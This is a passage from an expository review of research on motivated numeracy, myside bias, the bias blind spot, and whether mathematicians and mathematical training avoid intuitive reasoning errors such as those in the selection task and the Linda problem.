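In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (2017), Kahan, Peters and colleagues tested this hypothesis on 1,111 American adults. Some read about a trial of a new cream for skin rashes and had to say whether people who used it were more likely to get better or worse than people who didn't. They saw the four counts in this table but not the last two columns.

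| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Total | Share who got better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 298 | 74.8% |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 | 128 | 83.6% |

The cream did harm, since people who used it were less likely to recover. Many people see that 223 users recovered, the largest number in the table, and only 75 got worse, so they conclude that the cream works. This ignores what happened to people without the cream. Others compare the 223 users who recovered with the 107 non-users who did, ignoring that more than twice as many people used the cream. The researchers chose the counts so that both shortcuts would give the wrong answer. A quick way to get the right one is to compare the ratios of people who recovered to people who got worse, which are about three to one with the cream and about five to one without it.

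Another group saw the same counts with the column headings switched, so that 223 users got worse and 75 got better. In this version, 25% of users got better, compared with 16% of non-users, so the cream worked.

The remaining participants saw a table comparing cities that had banned people from carrying concealed handguns with cities that had not. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives the counts for one version, in which crime rose in 223 cities with a ban and fell in 75, and rose in 107 cities without a ban and fell in 21. Crime was more likely to fall in cities with a ban (25% against 16%), although the figure of 223 looks like evidence against the ban. The other version switched the headings, so the correct answer was that crime was more likely to rise in cities with a ban.

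Everyone also took a nine-question numeracy test. It included all three CRT problems, so it measured both numerical skill and resistance to lures, and reading the table correctly requires both. Most people (59%) misread their table. Even on the skin cream, only 48% of the more numerate half were right. Accuracy reached 75% only among people who answered at least seven numeracy questions correctly, roughly the top tenth. On the gun ban, 57% of that top group were right.

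### Two predictions about numerate partisans

Kahan and colleagues asked why Americans disagree so strongly about facts that researchers can investigate. One explanation, which they call the science comprehension thesis, is that people lack the skill to interpret evidence and rely on quick impressions instead. If so, highly numerate liberals and conservatives should both tend to read the gun table correctly, and their answers should differ less than those of liberals and conservatives who are less numerate.

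The rival explanation is the identity-protective cognition thesis. One citizen's opinion about guns has almost no effect on crime, but an opinion that offends friends and colleagues can do that citizen considerable harm. People therefore have a reason to hold their group's beliefs whatever the evidence shows. Numerate people have the same reason and more skill to act on it, so their answers should differ more between political groups.

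Suppose a quick look at the table suggests that the ban reduced crime, when in fact crime was more likely to rise. A liberal who supports the ban likes that impression and stops there. A conservative dislikes it and looks again, and a numerate conservative then finds the correct answer. When the headings are switched, the numerate liberal looks again instead. In this account, numerate people can always do the calculation but see a need for it only when they dislike the first answer.

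The results fitted the second thesis. The researchers used a statistical model to compare people who got three answers right on the numeracy test with people who got seven right. Among those with three, people who would welcome the correct answer were 25 percentage points more likely to find it than people who would not. The gap was 45 points among those with seven. Political views made no meaningful difference to answers about the skin cream.

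The next table shows the model's estimate of how much more likely, in percentage points, highly numerate people were to be right than less numerate people with the same politics.

| Politics | Correct answer | Advantage of high numeracy |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrat | Crime fell (welcome) | 32 (±20) |
| Conservative Republican | Crime rose (welcome) | 21 (±16) |
| Liberal Democrat | Crime rose (unwelcome) | 11 (±20) |
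| Conservative Republican | Crime fell (unwelcome) | 3 (±16) |

Numeracy clearly helped when the correct answer suited people's politics. When it didn't, the margins of error are so wide that numeracy could have been useless or quite helpful. The increase in the gap between the two sides is also uncertain, at 20 points plus or minus 16. One reason is that few participants were highly numerate. If about 110 scored seven or more, and half of them saw the gun table, only about 14 fell into each combination of political side and correct answer. The model also uses everyone else's answers, but a surprising result from so few highly numerate people needed replication.

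### Wanting an answer and expecting it

The experiment does not clearly separate what people want to be true from what they already believe. Most liberals hope and expect that a gun ban will reduce crime, while most conservatives expect the opposite. Either a hope or an expectation could lead people to accept a first impression of the data that fits it and question one that doesn't.

Questioning a surprising result is often sensible. Suppose a woman thinks there is an 80% chance that a study of gun bans will show a fall in crime, and knows that her quick reading of a table is right 75% of the time. If a glance suggests that crime fell, the chance that she has read the table correctly is

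(0.80 × 0.75) / (0.80 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.25) ≈ 0.92.

If a glance suggests that crime rose, the chance is

(0.20 × 0.75) / (0.20 × 0.75 + 0.80 × 0.25) ≈ 0.43.

She has good reason to recheck the second reading and much less reason to recheck the first, even if she doesn't care who is right about guns. Rechecking will usually give her the correct answer if she is numerate, but it may not help if she isn't. Numerate people could therefore disagree with each other more than less numerate people do, even if they have no wish to protect their group.

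An unexpected result in the original experiment suggests that expectations do matter. People with average political views and average numeracy were 26 percentage points more likely to read the gun table correctly when it showed crime rising than when it showed crime falling. Kahan and colleagues suggest that many people of all political views expected a ban not to work.

The philosophers Glüer-Pagin and Spectre (2024) raise a different objection in *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*. Motivated reasoning is supposed to distort how people weigh evidence, but a numerate conservative who recalculates because she dislikes her first impression gets the right answer by reasoning correctly. Her politics motivated her to do the calculation but didn't distort it.

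They also point out a gap in the account. Numerate people often do the calculation for the skin cream, which doesn't threaten their identity, so the absence of a threat can't explain why they stop early when the gun table seems to agree with them. Their expectations offer a simpler explanation than a possible fear of finding bad news. In the example above, a person with no idea whether the cream works should be only 75% confident in a quick reading, and so has more reason to check it than someone who should be 92% confident because the reading confirms a firm belief.

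The wrong answers are still wrong, because the question was what the numbers in the table showed, and someone who expects a ban to work can still see that a particular study found otherwise. Whether people stop checking because they want a result or because they expect it matters mainly for the claim that they are protecting their identity.

### The first failure to replicate and Kahan's reply

Later studies have tested two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that numerate people are still biased, doing better when the correct answer suits their side. The second is that numeracy increases this bias. Only the second claim, which was the surprising part of the original result, would mean that numeracy makes political agreement harder.

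Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”*, gave 76 Brown University undergraduates several problems each, including the gun-ban and skin-cream problems. In the 55 students they could analyse fully, they found a bias towards politically welcome answers, but no sign that it was larger in more numerate students.

Kahan objected to the claim that this study had failed to replicate his. In an email reproduced in *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), he pointed to the study's size and to the narrower range of numeracy and political views among its participants. Brandt (2017) made similar criticisms in *Key Insight*, a guest post on Kahan's blog. Only 1% of the students called themselves conservative, so the study could hardly test how conservatives behave. Each student also answered several problems, whereas people in the original experiment saw only one.

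The criticism of the sample size is fair, and Ballarini and Sloman themselves warned that their study might be too small. The original experiment estimated the effect of numeracy on the political gap to within 16 points. Other things being equal, an experiment with a tenth as many people would have a margin of error of about 50 points, which is too wide to detect an effect of 20 points. Kahan and Peters also responded to the critics by repeating the experiment with a diverse sample of 1,596 people, and they found the original pattern again.

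In the Brown study, half the students also had to choose among explanations of how to read the data, one of which described the correct comparison, before they answered. Accuracy rose from 43% to 68% among the more numerate students and fell from 28% to 13% among the less numerate. The political bias shrank in both groups, and in the more numerate group it fell from 25 points to 3. It seems that numerate students could recognise the right method when they saw it but had not always thought of using it. However, students who saw the explanations also scored somewhat higher on the numeracy test, and about a third of the numerate ones suspected that the study was about bias, so the explanations may not fully account for these changes.

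### Larger replications

Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, replaced the gun ban with a strict immigration policy that might raise or lower radicalisation among recent immigrants. Their 746 participants, most of them British, were given the same counts as Kahan's participants. People again did better when the correct answer suited their politics, but the bias was no larger among the more numerate, and any difference was far from statistically significant.

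This study has its own weaknesses. It had fewer than the planned 1,600 participants because the researchers could not afford that many. Everyone spent ten minutes researching the topic or a related one online before seeing the table, which may have changed how they approached it. The numeracy test was also easy, with an average score of 5.4 out of 7, so it could not distinguish good performers from very good ones. This matters because highly numerate people were the ones who had stood out in the original experiment.

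Connor and colleagues nevertheless say that they reproduced "the motivated numeracy effect", by which they mean the political bias itself. They also list several earlier successful replications, including a study of 504 Australians that used climate change instead of guns. Because the same label can cover both claims, a reader counting replications needs to check which claim each study supports.

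Lind and colleagues tested 1,015 people on data about the effect of taking in refugees. About 69% answered correctly when the correct answer fitted their outlook, and 51% when it didn't. This gap was not larger among people with more numerical ability. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), by Persson and colleagues, tested whether the gap grows with numeracy, using an analysis plan that the researchers had fixed in advance. It also found that people read tables more accurately when the correct answer suited their politics. On numeracy, Glüer-Pagin and Spectre count it as a failure to replicate, while other reviewers call its results mixed.

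Kahan and Peters had argued that a proper test needs a large sample that represents ordinary Americans. To meet this standard, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, tested 2,355 people from a panel recruited at random from the American population. One of the original authors agreed beforehand that the panel was representative enough. Each person saw one table, with the original counts, about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes.

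People were 9 percentage points more likely to be right when the correct answer suited their political side. Numeracy helped almost exactly as much when the answer was unwelcome as when it was welcome (coefficients of 0.110 and 0.111). This contradicts the central result of the original study, in which numeracy seemed to help mainly people who liked the correct answer.

The results for gun control alone leaned in the opposite direction from Kahan's. The political gap was 19 points among the less numerate half and only 2 points among the more numerate half, though the difference between those gaps could be due to chance. The pattern for the tax question was closer to Kahan's, but it was also not statistically significant. Only about 470 people saw each of the five topics, so the results for single topics are less precise than the overall result.

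Stagnaro and colleagues also asked people about their beliefs before showing them the table. People were 6 points more accurate when the correct answer matched their prior belief and 8 points more accurate when it matched their political identity, with each estimate controlling for the other. This suggests that prior beliefs don't account for the whole bias. But survey answers measure beliefs imperfectly, so some of the 8 points may still come from prior belief.

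### Topics without a political bias

Political disagreement about a subject doesn't guarantee a biased reading of data about it. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* reports a study in which 1,114 people read tables about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and other topics that had bitterly divided American politicians. Democrats and Republicans did about equally well on every topic. On some topics, however, both groups read one version of the table much better than the other, as would happen if they shared an expectation about the answer.

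That finding is evidence against a simple form of the identity-protective thesis, because opinions about masks and vaccines seemed to indicate political loyalty at least as clearly as opinions about immigration did. It is less informative about whether numeracy increases political bias, because no such bias appeared.

### Making the calculation easier

If people misread unwelcome tables because the calculation is hard and the shortcut is easy, removing the calculation should help. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, tried this in two British experiments with 974 and 1,004 people. The political table showed whether support for Islamic extremism had risen or fallen in German towns after they relaxed their rules on Muslim prayer rooms. The researchers expected a rise to fit the views of people who scored high on a scale of right-wing authoritarianism,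 and a fall to fit the views of low scorers.

Participants saw the same table twice. In the first experiment, the researchers added a written explanation of the whole calculation the second time. Accuracy improved, but the political bias shrank only slightly, perhaps because many people didn't read the explanation. In the second experiment, the researchers instead printed the percentages beside the counts.

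| Group and table | Correct when the answer fitted their views | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Low scorers, counts only | 66% | 47% |
| Low scorers, with percentages | 87% | 74% |
| High scorers, counts only | 64% | 31% |
| High scorers, with percentages | 64% | 62% |

Among high scorers, showing the percentages doubled accuracy on unwelcome tables but made no difference on welcome ones. These people were evidently willing to report an unwelcome result once it was easy to see. This is evidence against the idea that they would defend their side at any cost, and is consistent with the view that they had lacked either the skill or the inclination to calculate. However, no comparison group saw the plain table twice, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look.

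Gustafsson and colleagues checked in their first experiment whether either side's bias depended on numeracy, and found that it did not. This was a weak test, because it included only the 323 people with the most extreme scores on the authoritarianism scale. Numerate people did lose part of their advantage when the topic was political. In the first experiment, 89% of them read the skin-cream table correctly and 68% read the prayer-room table correctly, while less numerate people did about equally badly on both. The drop was smaller in the second experiment, from 85% to 75%. A political topic may therefore make numerate people less careful in general without making them more partisan.

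Easier numbers alone had less effect in an earlier online experiment that Gustafsson and colleagues discuss. Its 1,202 participants did better on easier tables, but the political bias remained and was about the same size at every level of numeracy. The experiment's design weakens this evidence against Kahan's account. One of the common shortcuts gave the right answer on every table, so people whose first impression was unwelcome gained nothing by calculating.

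### Enlarging a bias and failing to remove it

Before their own study, Stagnaro and colleagues counted one independent team that had found a larger bias among numerate people, six studies that had not, and three with mixed results. Several of the six were small or changed the task, so the count alone is not conclusive. Their own study was large and kept the original task, apart from adding topics, and it found no larger bias among numerate people. Numeracy may increase the bias on some topics or at some times, but there is now little reason to expect this in general.

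The more modest claim has held up much better. In most of these studies, people read the table more accurately when it favoured their side, and numerate people usually showed about the same gap as everyone else. Numeracy can still help, though. If less numerate people were right about 45% of welcome tables and 36% of unwelcome ones, and more numerate people were right about 65% and 56%, the gap would be 9 points in both groups, but the more numerate group would make far fewer mistakes, including mistakes about evidence they dislike.

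This resembles the results on other tasks where numeracy improved performance but left a bias in place. Numerate people can do the calculation once they see that the table needs one, but politics seems to affect how often people of every ability see this.

### Myside bias and intelligence

Tables of counts are a narrow test of myside bias, and most political arguments contain no arithmetic. In 2013, Stanovich, West and Toplak reviewed a wider range of evidence, including studies in which people judged arguments or produced their own. According to Ballarini and Sloman, Stanovich and his colleagues found that myside bias was uncorrelated with cognitive ability when nothing in the task drew attention to the conflict between a person's view and the evidence.

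In one such task, Stanovich and West told American students that a particular German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash, and 78% thought the United States should ban it. Other students read that an American car, the Ford Explorer, was just as dangerous, and only 51% thought Germany should ban it. Students with high SAT scores showed the bias about as strongly as the rest.

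The two researchers had found much the same in 2007, when they asked more than 1,400 students about factual claims they might judge differently depending on their personal circumstances. Smokers, for instance, might be slow to accept a claim about the harm of smoking. Across eight comparisons, the researchers found very little evidence that more able students were less biased. Here too, people on each side may have had different information, so some of the disagreement may not have come from bias. The experiment with the cars is a better test of bias because both groups received the same facts.

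Each student read about only one car, so nothing prompted them to imagine the reverse case. Stanovich and West's framework therefore predicts the lack of correlation.

Some evidence suggests that reflective people are more biased. Kahan reported in 2013 that people with higher CRT scores were more inclined to credit evidence when it supported their political outlook, even though the evidence was not numerical. Surveys have also found that Americans who know more science disagree more along party lines about climate change. These surveys can't show that knowledge causes bias, because people who follow a subject closely also hear more of their own side's arguments. Kahan's CRT result also calls for some caution, because the similar result for numeracy has mostly failed to replicate.

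### The bias blind spot

People might correct for a bias if they knew they had it, but many believe that other people are more biased than they are, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) described several classic biases to students and asked them to rate how prone they were to each one and how prone other people were.

On average, the students thought others were more prone than themselves to most of the biases. This blind spot was no smaller in students with greater cognitive ability, and if anything was slightly larger. Students without the blind spot were no better at avoiding the biases.

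An able student who claims to be less biased than average may be right. Ability protects against some biases, and the student's self-rating may partly reflect experience of being right. But an able person who expects the same protection against every bias will be overconfident. The slightly larger blind spot may come from people who generalise from problems they are good at to problems they are not good at.

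Scopelliti and colleagues (2015) later built a more reliable questionnaire for measuring the blind spot and found that it was largely separate from intelligence and decision-making ability. People with a large blind spot were more likely to ignore advice and gained less from training against another bias. So there is good evidence that intelligence doesn't remove the blind spot, but less evidence that it makes the blind spot bigger.

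People who think of bias as other people's problem have little reason to recheck their own answers. Consistent with this, Jackson and colleagues found that people who were less sure of themselves did better on bias tasks. But as the students without a blind spot showed, admitting to a bias is not enough to avoid it, because a person must also recognise when it is affecting their reasoning.

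## Mathematicians, statisticians and experiments that teach mathematics

Few people who do well on numeracy tests use mathematics for a living. If skill with numbers were enough to prevent intuitive errors, mathematicians and statisticians should make very few, at least on problems about probability and logic.

### Small samples and the Linda problem

In 1971, Tversky and Kahneman published the results of a questionnaire they had handed out at meetings of the Mathematical Psychology Group and the American Psychological Association. Respondents read about an experiment on 20 people that had confirmed a theory with a statistically significant result. They then estimated the probability that 10 more people, analyzed separately, would also give a significant result in a test for an effect in one direction only. The median answer was 85%. A reasonable estimate is 48%, but only 9 of the 84 respondents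 answered between 40% and 60%.

Someone who knows the subject can work this out in one line. The first result had a *z* score of 2.23, which means that the effect was 2.23 times as large as its likely chance error. If the effect is really that large, half as many people should give a *z* score of about

2.23 × √(10/20) ≈ 1.58.

A significant result requires 1.645, so the second experiment has slightly less than an even chance of success. Many of the respondents used tests like this in their own research and could surely have followed the calculation. They seem to have relied instead on a feeling that even a small sample will closely resemble the population. The questionnaire recorded only their answers, so it can't confirm this.

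In 1983, Tversky and Kahneman gave the Linda problem to groups with three levels of statistical training. Participants ranked eight statements about Linda by probability, including that she was a bank teller and that she was a feminist bank teller. Among undergraduates with no background in statistics, 89% ranked "feminist bank teller" as more likely than "bank teller". So did 90% of graduate students who had taken some statistics, and 85% of doctoral students in decision science who had taken advanced courses in probability.

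Training made more of a difference when people could easily see which statements to compare. In a shorter version without the other six statements, only 36% of social science graduate students with several statistics courses made the error, compared with more than 80% of undergraduates. The doctoral students must have known that a combination can't be more likely than one of its parts, so the 85% who made the error seem not to have noticed that the rule applied.

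### The selection task

The psychologist Peter Wason devised a problem that requires logic but no arithmetic. Four cards on a table show D, K, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to decide which cards need to be turned over to check whether all four follow the rule that every card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other.

Only a D paired with a number other than 3 breaks the rule. The D card might have the wrong number on its back, and the 7 card might have a D on its back, so the answer is D and 7. Turning over the 3 is pointless because the rule allows any letter to go with a 3. Only about 10% of people get this right. Many show matching bias by choosing D and 3, the two cards named in the rule.

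Inglis and Simpson (2004), in *Mathematicians and the Selection Task*, put the problem online for students and staff at the University of Warwick. The respondents were 260 mathematics students, 21 mathematics staff and 123 history students.

| Cards chosen | Mathematics students | Mathematics staff | History students |
|---|---|---|---|
| D and 7 (correct) | 29% | 43% | 8% |
| D only | 35% | 24% | 22% |
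| D and 3 | 6% | 5% | 33% |
| D, K and 7 | 13% | 14% | 1% |
| All four | 8% | 0% | 19% |
| Other | 8% | 14% | 17% |

The mathematicians did much better than the historians, but more than half of them still got it wrong. The 43% figure for staff comes from only 21 people, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 65%. Only a quarter to a third of those invited took part, and they were unsupervised.

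The groups also made different mistakes. About 62% of the history students turned over the 3, compared with 20% of the mathematics students and 19% of the staff. Mathematicians who went wrong usually chose only the D, which is like giving a wrong answer on the CRT other than the intuitive one.

Inglis and Simpson suggest that mathematicians think of D and 3 first, like everyone else, but are more used to checking their work. When they check, they see that the 3 is unnecessary. Some people then stop, satisfied that they have caught a mistake, while others check again and realise that they need the 7. In a few pilot interviews, mathematics students went through these steps in this order.

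Inglis and Simpson (2005) later gave the task to other students under time pressure. Only 13% of the mathematics students were correct and 24% chose D and 3, according to *Does mathematics training lead to better logical thinking and reasoning?* (Cresswell and Speelman, 2020). Both figures are worse than in the untimed study, as we would expect if mathematicians need time to reject the 3 and find the 7, though the two samples may have differed in other ways. In an eye-tracking study that Cresswell and Speelman also describe, mathematically trained students who avoided the usual wrong card had spent longer considering it.

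Most people can follow the logic in a familiar setting. *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, 1988) describes a version in which people check that every receipt for more than $20 has a signature on the back. People readily see that they need to check the large amounts and the unsigned backs, which correspond to the D and the 7. A rule about what people must do seems to prompt them to look for someone breaking it, unlike a rule about letters and numbers.

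### Mathematics students and professors

Cresswell and Speelman gave 197 people at an Australian university the selection task, the CRT and several other problems on paper. The groups ranged from first-year students with weak school results in mathematics, who had to take one course for degrees such as biology, to research academics in the mathematical sciences. Three of the problems were:

- Two drivers race over 100 miles. One drives at 50 miles per hour throughout, while the other drives the first half at 45 and the second half at 55. Many people expect a tie, but the steady driver wins by about 73 seconds because the other spends more time at the slower speed.
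- Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? Most people say that there isn't enough information, but the answer is yes. If Anne is married, she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her.
- About 45 babies are born each day in a large hospital and 15 in a small one. Which hospital has more days on which over 60% of the babies are boys? Many people say that there is no difference. The answer is the small hospital, with about 55 such days a year against 25, because percentages vary more in small samples.

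The table shows the share of each group that answered correctly.

| Problem | First year, introductory | First year, standard | First year, advanced | Second year, advanced | Academics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bat and ball | 60% | 89% | 100% | 93% | 90% |
| Widgets | 48% | 74% | 82% | 82% | 87% |
| Lily pads | 55% | 78% | 85% | 82% | 100% |
| Selection task | 5% | 4% | 12% | 39% | 37% |
| Two drivers | 16% | 19% | 56% | 64% | 73% |
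| Jack and Anne | 19% | 19% | 29% | 48% | 53% |
| Two hospitals | 32% | 48% | 44% | 52% | 47% |

Only two of the 30 academics gave the wrong answer of 10 cents to the bat-and-ball problem, but half gave the usual wrong answer to the hospital problem. The differences between the five groups on the hospital problem could be due to chance. Cresswell and Speelman point out that this problem requires some knowledge of sampling, which not every mathematician studies. Some of these academics may therefore have lacked the relevant knowledge, which Stanovich calls mindware.

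That explanation doesn't fit the Jack and Anne problem. Mathematicians often prove a statement by dividing it into cases and showing that it holds in each, which is all this problem requires. Yet 47% of the academics said the answer could not be determined. They very probably knew the method but did not think to use it.

People with more training took somewhat longer to complete the questionnaire (a correlation of 0.25), so their better scores may partly reflect more careful work. Some may also have seen the problems before. The researchers asked about this but couldn't use the replies, because some people confused having seen these particular problems with being used to puzzles in general.

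### Experts on school arithmetic

Even very simple arithmetic can mislead experts if the wording points them towards the wrong method. Gros, Sander and Thibaut (2019), in *When masters of abstraction run into a concrete wall*, used problems like these:

- Paul has some red marbles and some blue ones, 14 in total. Jolene has as many blue marbles as Paul, and some green ones. She has two fewer green marbles than Paul has red ones. How many marbles does Jolene have?
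- Sofia sets off on a trip and arrives at 14:00. Fred leaves at the same time, but his trip takes two hours less. When does he arrive?

Both answers come from 14 − 2 = 12. On the marble problem, though, people tend to want the number of red or blue marbles first, which the problem doesn't give and they don't need. If Paul has *r* red and *b* blue marbles, then *r* + *b* = 14, and Jolene has *b* + (*r* − 2) = 12.

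The researchers showed people the subtraction and asked whether it was the correct solution or the problem lacked the necessary information. A group of 85 adults who had been to university but had not specialised in mathematics answered correctly 81% of the time on problems about time, height or floors of a building, which people naturally picture along a line. They answered correctly only 47% of the time on problems about marbles, prices or weights, which people picture as separate groups. Correct answers took about 34 seconds on the second kind of problem, compared with 27 on the first.

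Expert mathematicians showed the same pattern in a second experiment but did better, correctly answering about 95% of problems that suggest a line and 76% of those that suggest groups. The sum was shown on the screen, so the experts who rejected it must have misjudged the problem's structure rather than the arithmetic. In a University of Geneva press release, Sander concluded that people, including experts, "can't reason in a totally abstract manner".

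Mathematicians also show traces of a mistake that children make with fractions. Some schoolchildren think that 1/4 is larger than 1/3 because 4 is larger than 3, which researchers call the natural number bias. *The natural number bias and magnitude representation in fraction comparison by expert mathematicians* (Obersteiner, Van Dooren and colleagues, 2013) found that experts still showed some of this bias when two fractions shared a numerator or denominator, but not when all four numbers were different. With a shared number, people can compare the other two numbers without considering the size of either fraction, and using this shortcut seems to bring back the bias.

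Experts don't always show the bias. Obersteiner, Van Hoof and colleagues (2016) gave eighth-grade students and expert mathematicians the same problems about multiplication and division in algebraic expressions. The students were clearly biased by what they knew of whole numbers, such as that multiplying makes things bigger, while the experts showed no sign of this bias in accuracy or speed. The researchers think the experts had developed good intuitions about algebra, so they didn't have a wrong first answer to correct.

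### The Monty Hall problem

A contestant on a game show picks one of three doors. One hides a car and the other two hide goats. The host, who knows where the car is and always reveals a goat, opens one of the remaining doors and offers the contestant the chance to switch. Switching wins two times in three, because the first choice is right one time in three whatever the host does. Most people think the two closed doors are equally likely to hide the car.

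When the columnist Marilyn vos Savant gave this answer in *Parade* magazine in 1990, thousands of readers wrote to say she was wrong. Many of them had doctorates and some taught mathematics. The great mathematician Paul Erdős reportedly refused to believe the answer until he saw a computer simulation. These stories show that experts can be very sure of a wrong answer, but we can't infer from them how often this happens, because mathematicians who agreed with the column had little reason to write in. The original wording also omitted the condition that the host always reveals a goat, which the answer depends on.

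### Training or selection

Mathematicians do better than other people on several of these problems, but this comparison can't show whether mathematics improved their reasoning, because people who already reason carefully may be more likely to choose mathematics and stay in it. The idea that studying mathematics trains the mind in general goes back to Plato, and psychologists call it the theory of formal discipline. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Education and a Civil Society*, William James ridiculed the theory, and Edward Thorndike concluded that practice at one task improves performance on other tasks much less than people suppose.

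Researchers can test the same students before and after they study mathematics to separate the effects of training from those of selection. Attridge and Inglis (2013), in *Advanced Mathematical Study and the Development of Conditional Reasoning Skills*, did this with students in England aged about 16, who had just become free to drop mathematics. They compared 44 students who had chosen mathematics with 38 who had chosen English literature but not mathematics, testing both groups at the start and end of the school year.

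The mathematics students began the year well ahead on the CRT, avoiding the lure on an average of 1.79 of the three problems, compared with 0.89 for the literature students. At the end of the year, the averages were 1.98 and 1.11, so the advanced course, a year of algebra, calculus and trigonometry, did not widen the gap. On Raven's matrices, the mathematics students also started ahead and the gap did not widen.

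This is some of the best evidence that mathematicians' high CRT scores come partly from selection. It doesn't prove that mathematics teaching has no effect on the scores, because the students had already had many years of compulsory lessons, and a sample of 82 could easily miss a small improvement.

The mathematics students' reasoning about "if *p*, then *q*" statements did change. The researchers tested this with rules such as "if the letter is T, then the number is 7".

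| Inference from the rule | Valid in standard logic? | Mathematics students after a year |
|---|---|---|
| The letter is T, so the number is 7 | Yes | Accepted it more often |
| The letter is not T, so the number is not 7 | No | Accepted it less often |
| The number is 7, so the letter is T | No | Accepted it less often |
| The number is not 7, so the letter is not T | Yes | Accepted it less often |

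The literature students' answers did not reliably change. The mathematics students became better at rejecting the two invalid inferences, but also less willing to accept a valid one. They seem to have come to read the rule as applying only to cards with a T. Attridge and Inglis suggest that this comes from routine work such as solving equations, in which students start from an assumption and work forwards. The course taught no formal logic, and changes in CRT or Raven's scores did not explain the shift.

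Someone who reads rules in this way will probably turn over only the D card in the selection task, which is the most common mistake among mathematics students at Warwick. These students may therefore have left out the 7 because their training taught them to reason forwards from the D, rather than because they stopped checking too soon.

It is unclear how much further study of mathematics helps. Attridge and Inglis describe an earlier study in which mathematics undergraduates reasoned about such rules differently from equally intelligent students in other subjects, but their reasoning did not change during their first year at university. In the Australian study, by contrast, 12% of advanced first-year students and 39% of advanced second-year students solved the selection task. However, the two year groups were different people, and the difference was not statistically significant after the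 researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

### Two years of graduate school

Lehman and colleagues asked whether the effects of other kinds of training match what they teach. They tested University of Michigan graduate students in psychology, medicine, law and chemistry on arrival and retested many of them two years later. Some questions were about scientific studies and others about everyday life.

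In one of the everyday questions, people have to choose the reason why the best baseball batter usually has an average of about .450 after two weeks of the season, but nobody has ever finished a season with an average that high. The right answer is that a very high average early on may be a fluke. In the wrong options, the cause is stress, or pitchers who improve or try harder against a successful batter. The question doesn't mention probability or samples, so people have to recognise for themselves that chance is relevant, although they have the advantage of seeing the right answer among the options.

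Psychology students improved a great deal on questions about statistics and research methods, and medical students improved less, but clearly. Law and chemistry students showed no reliable change. On problems like the selection task, psychology, medical and law students improved, but chemistry students did not. The law students had presumably practised a lot with permissions and obligations, which have the same logical form as these problems.

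The researchers tried to rule out other explanations. First-year and third-year students in each subject had similar admissions scores. A separate group of 129 medical students took the test twice in about six weeks and did no better the second time, so the gains did not come from familiarity with the test. In a partial repeat at the University of California, Los Angeles, first-year students in the social branches of psychology answered 41% of the statistics and methods questions correctly, and third-year students answered 64%. In chemistry, the figures were 29% and 34%.

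The students still chose their own subjects, and only 18 chemists took the Michigan test twice, so the study could have missed a modest improvement in chemistry. But if the pattern is right, the kind of mathematics people learn matters. Chemists use plenty of mathematics, but their early training covers little about chance or causes that are hard to disentangle. Psychologists and doctors deal with both regularly, and they learned to recognise them in a story about baseball, outside their own fields.

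Short lessons can have a similar effect. Lehman and colleagues cite experiments in which a brief lesson on the law of large numbers, the principle that larger samples give more reliable averages, improved people's answers to everyday problems. Their answers improved as much on topics the lesson had not used as on the one it had. Neilens (2005), in *Training and Dual Processes in Human Thinking*, also found that such lessons led to more statistical answers, but they eliminated bias only in people's written justifications. People may learn to give good statistical reasons before they learn to use them when making judgments.

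Lessons in formal logic have helped less. Lehman and colleagues, and also Attridge and Inglis, describe work in which a university logic course with about 40 hours of teaching did not improve performance on the selection task, but a brief lesson on how to check whether someone has met an obligation did. The students on the logic course had learned the relevant rule, but they evidently didn't think of it when they saw the cards.

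### An experiment that improved numeracy

The students in the long-term studies had all chosen their own subjects, a problem that an experiment can avoid by assigning people to training at random. For *The causal impact of objective numeracy on judgments*, Chesney, Shoots-Reinhard and Peters (2021) recruited Americans online for six training sessions of 20 to 30 minutes each. Some practised approximate arithmetic by quickly estimating the sum or difference of two numbers. Others did the same with clouds of dots instead of numerals. A control group practised remembering the order in which squares lit up in a grid. The researchers told everyone that they were practising skills related to mathematical ability, so that all the groups would expect similar benefits.

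The analysis included 321 people. After the last session, those who had practised arithmetic solved an average of about 3.9 of seven word problems on probability and percentages, compared with 3.4 in the control group. Practising with dots worked about as well as practising with numerals. The training did not improve performance on ordinary sums such as (36 − 214) + 202, even though these seem closer to what people had practised. The researchers tested everyone on such sums before and after the training but gave the word problems only at the end, so they couldn't measure how much any one person had improved on the word problems.

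Before the word problems, people had also estimated risks, such as the chance of having something stolen in the next year and in the next five years. Trained people gave fewer estimates that contradicted each other. By one scoring method, 33% of answers were inconsistent in the trained groups and 42% in the control group, a difference just short of statistical significance; by another, the difference was significant. Sinayev and Peters had found that numerate people make more consistent estimates of this kind, and this experiment suggests that numeracy is part of the cause.

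The evidence is promising but thin. A statistical analysis suggested that better scores on the word problems accounted for the gain in consistency, but those scores were not randomly assigned. The researchers also accept that a week or two of arithmetic may have made people more likely to see a need to calculate without making them better at it. Fewer than half of the people assigned to training finished the study, although the dropout rate was similar in the arithmetic and control groups.

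Chesney and colleagues had also hoped to test the framing of exam scores and numerate people's tendency to find a bet more attractive when it includes a small loss. Neither task showed its usual relationship with numeracy in this sample, so the researchers couldn't use them to test the training. They therefore found a benefit for only one kind of judgment, which itself depends on making numbers agree, and they didn't test later whether that benefit lasted.

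They mention a longer experiment, published in 2017, by Peters and others with psychology undergraduates taking a nine-week statistics course. An exercise designed to make the course feel less threatening raised the students' numeracy scores and affected their health and financial outcomes. That is a wider benefit than consistent estimates of risk, but the exercise may also have changed the students' confidence, which could affect such outcomes independently of numeracy.

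### Explaining the bat-and-ball problem

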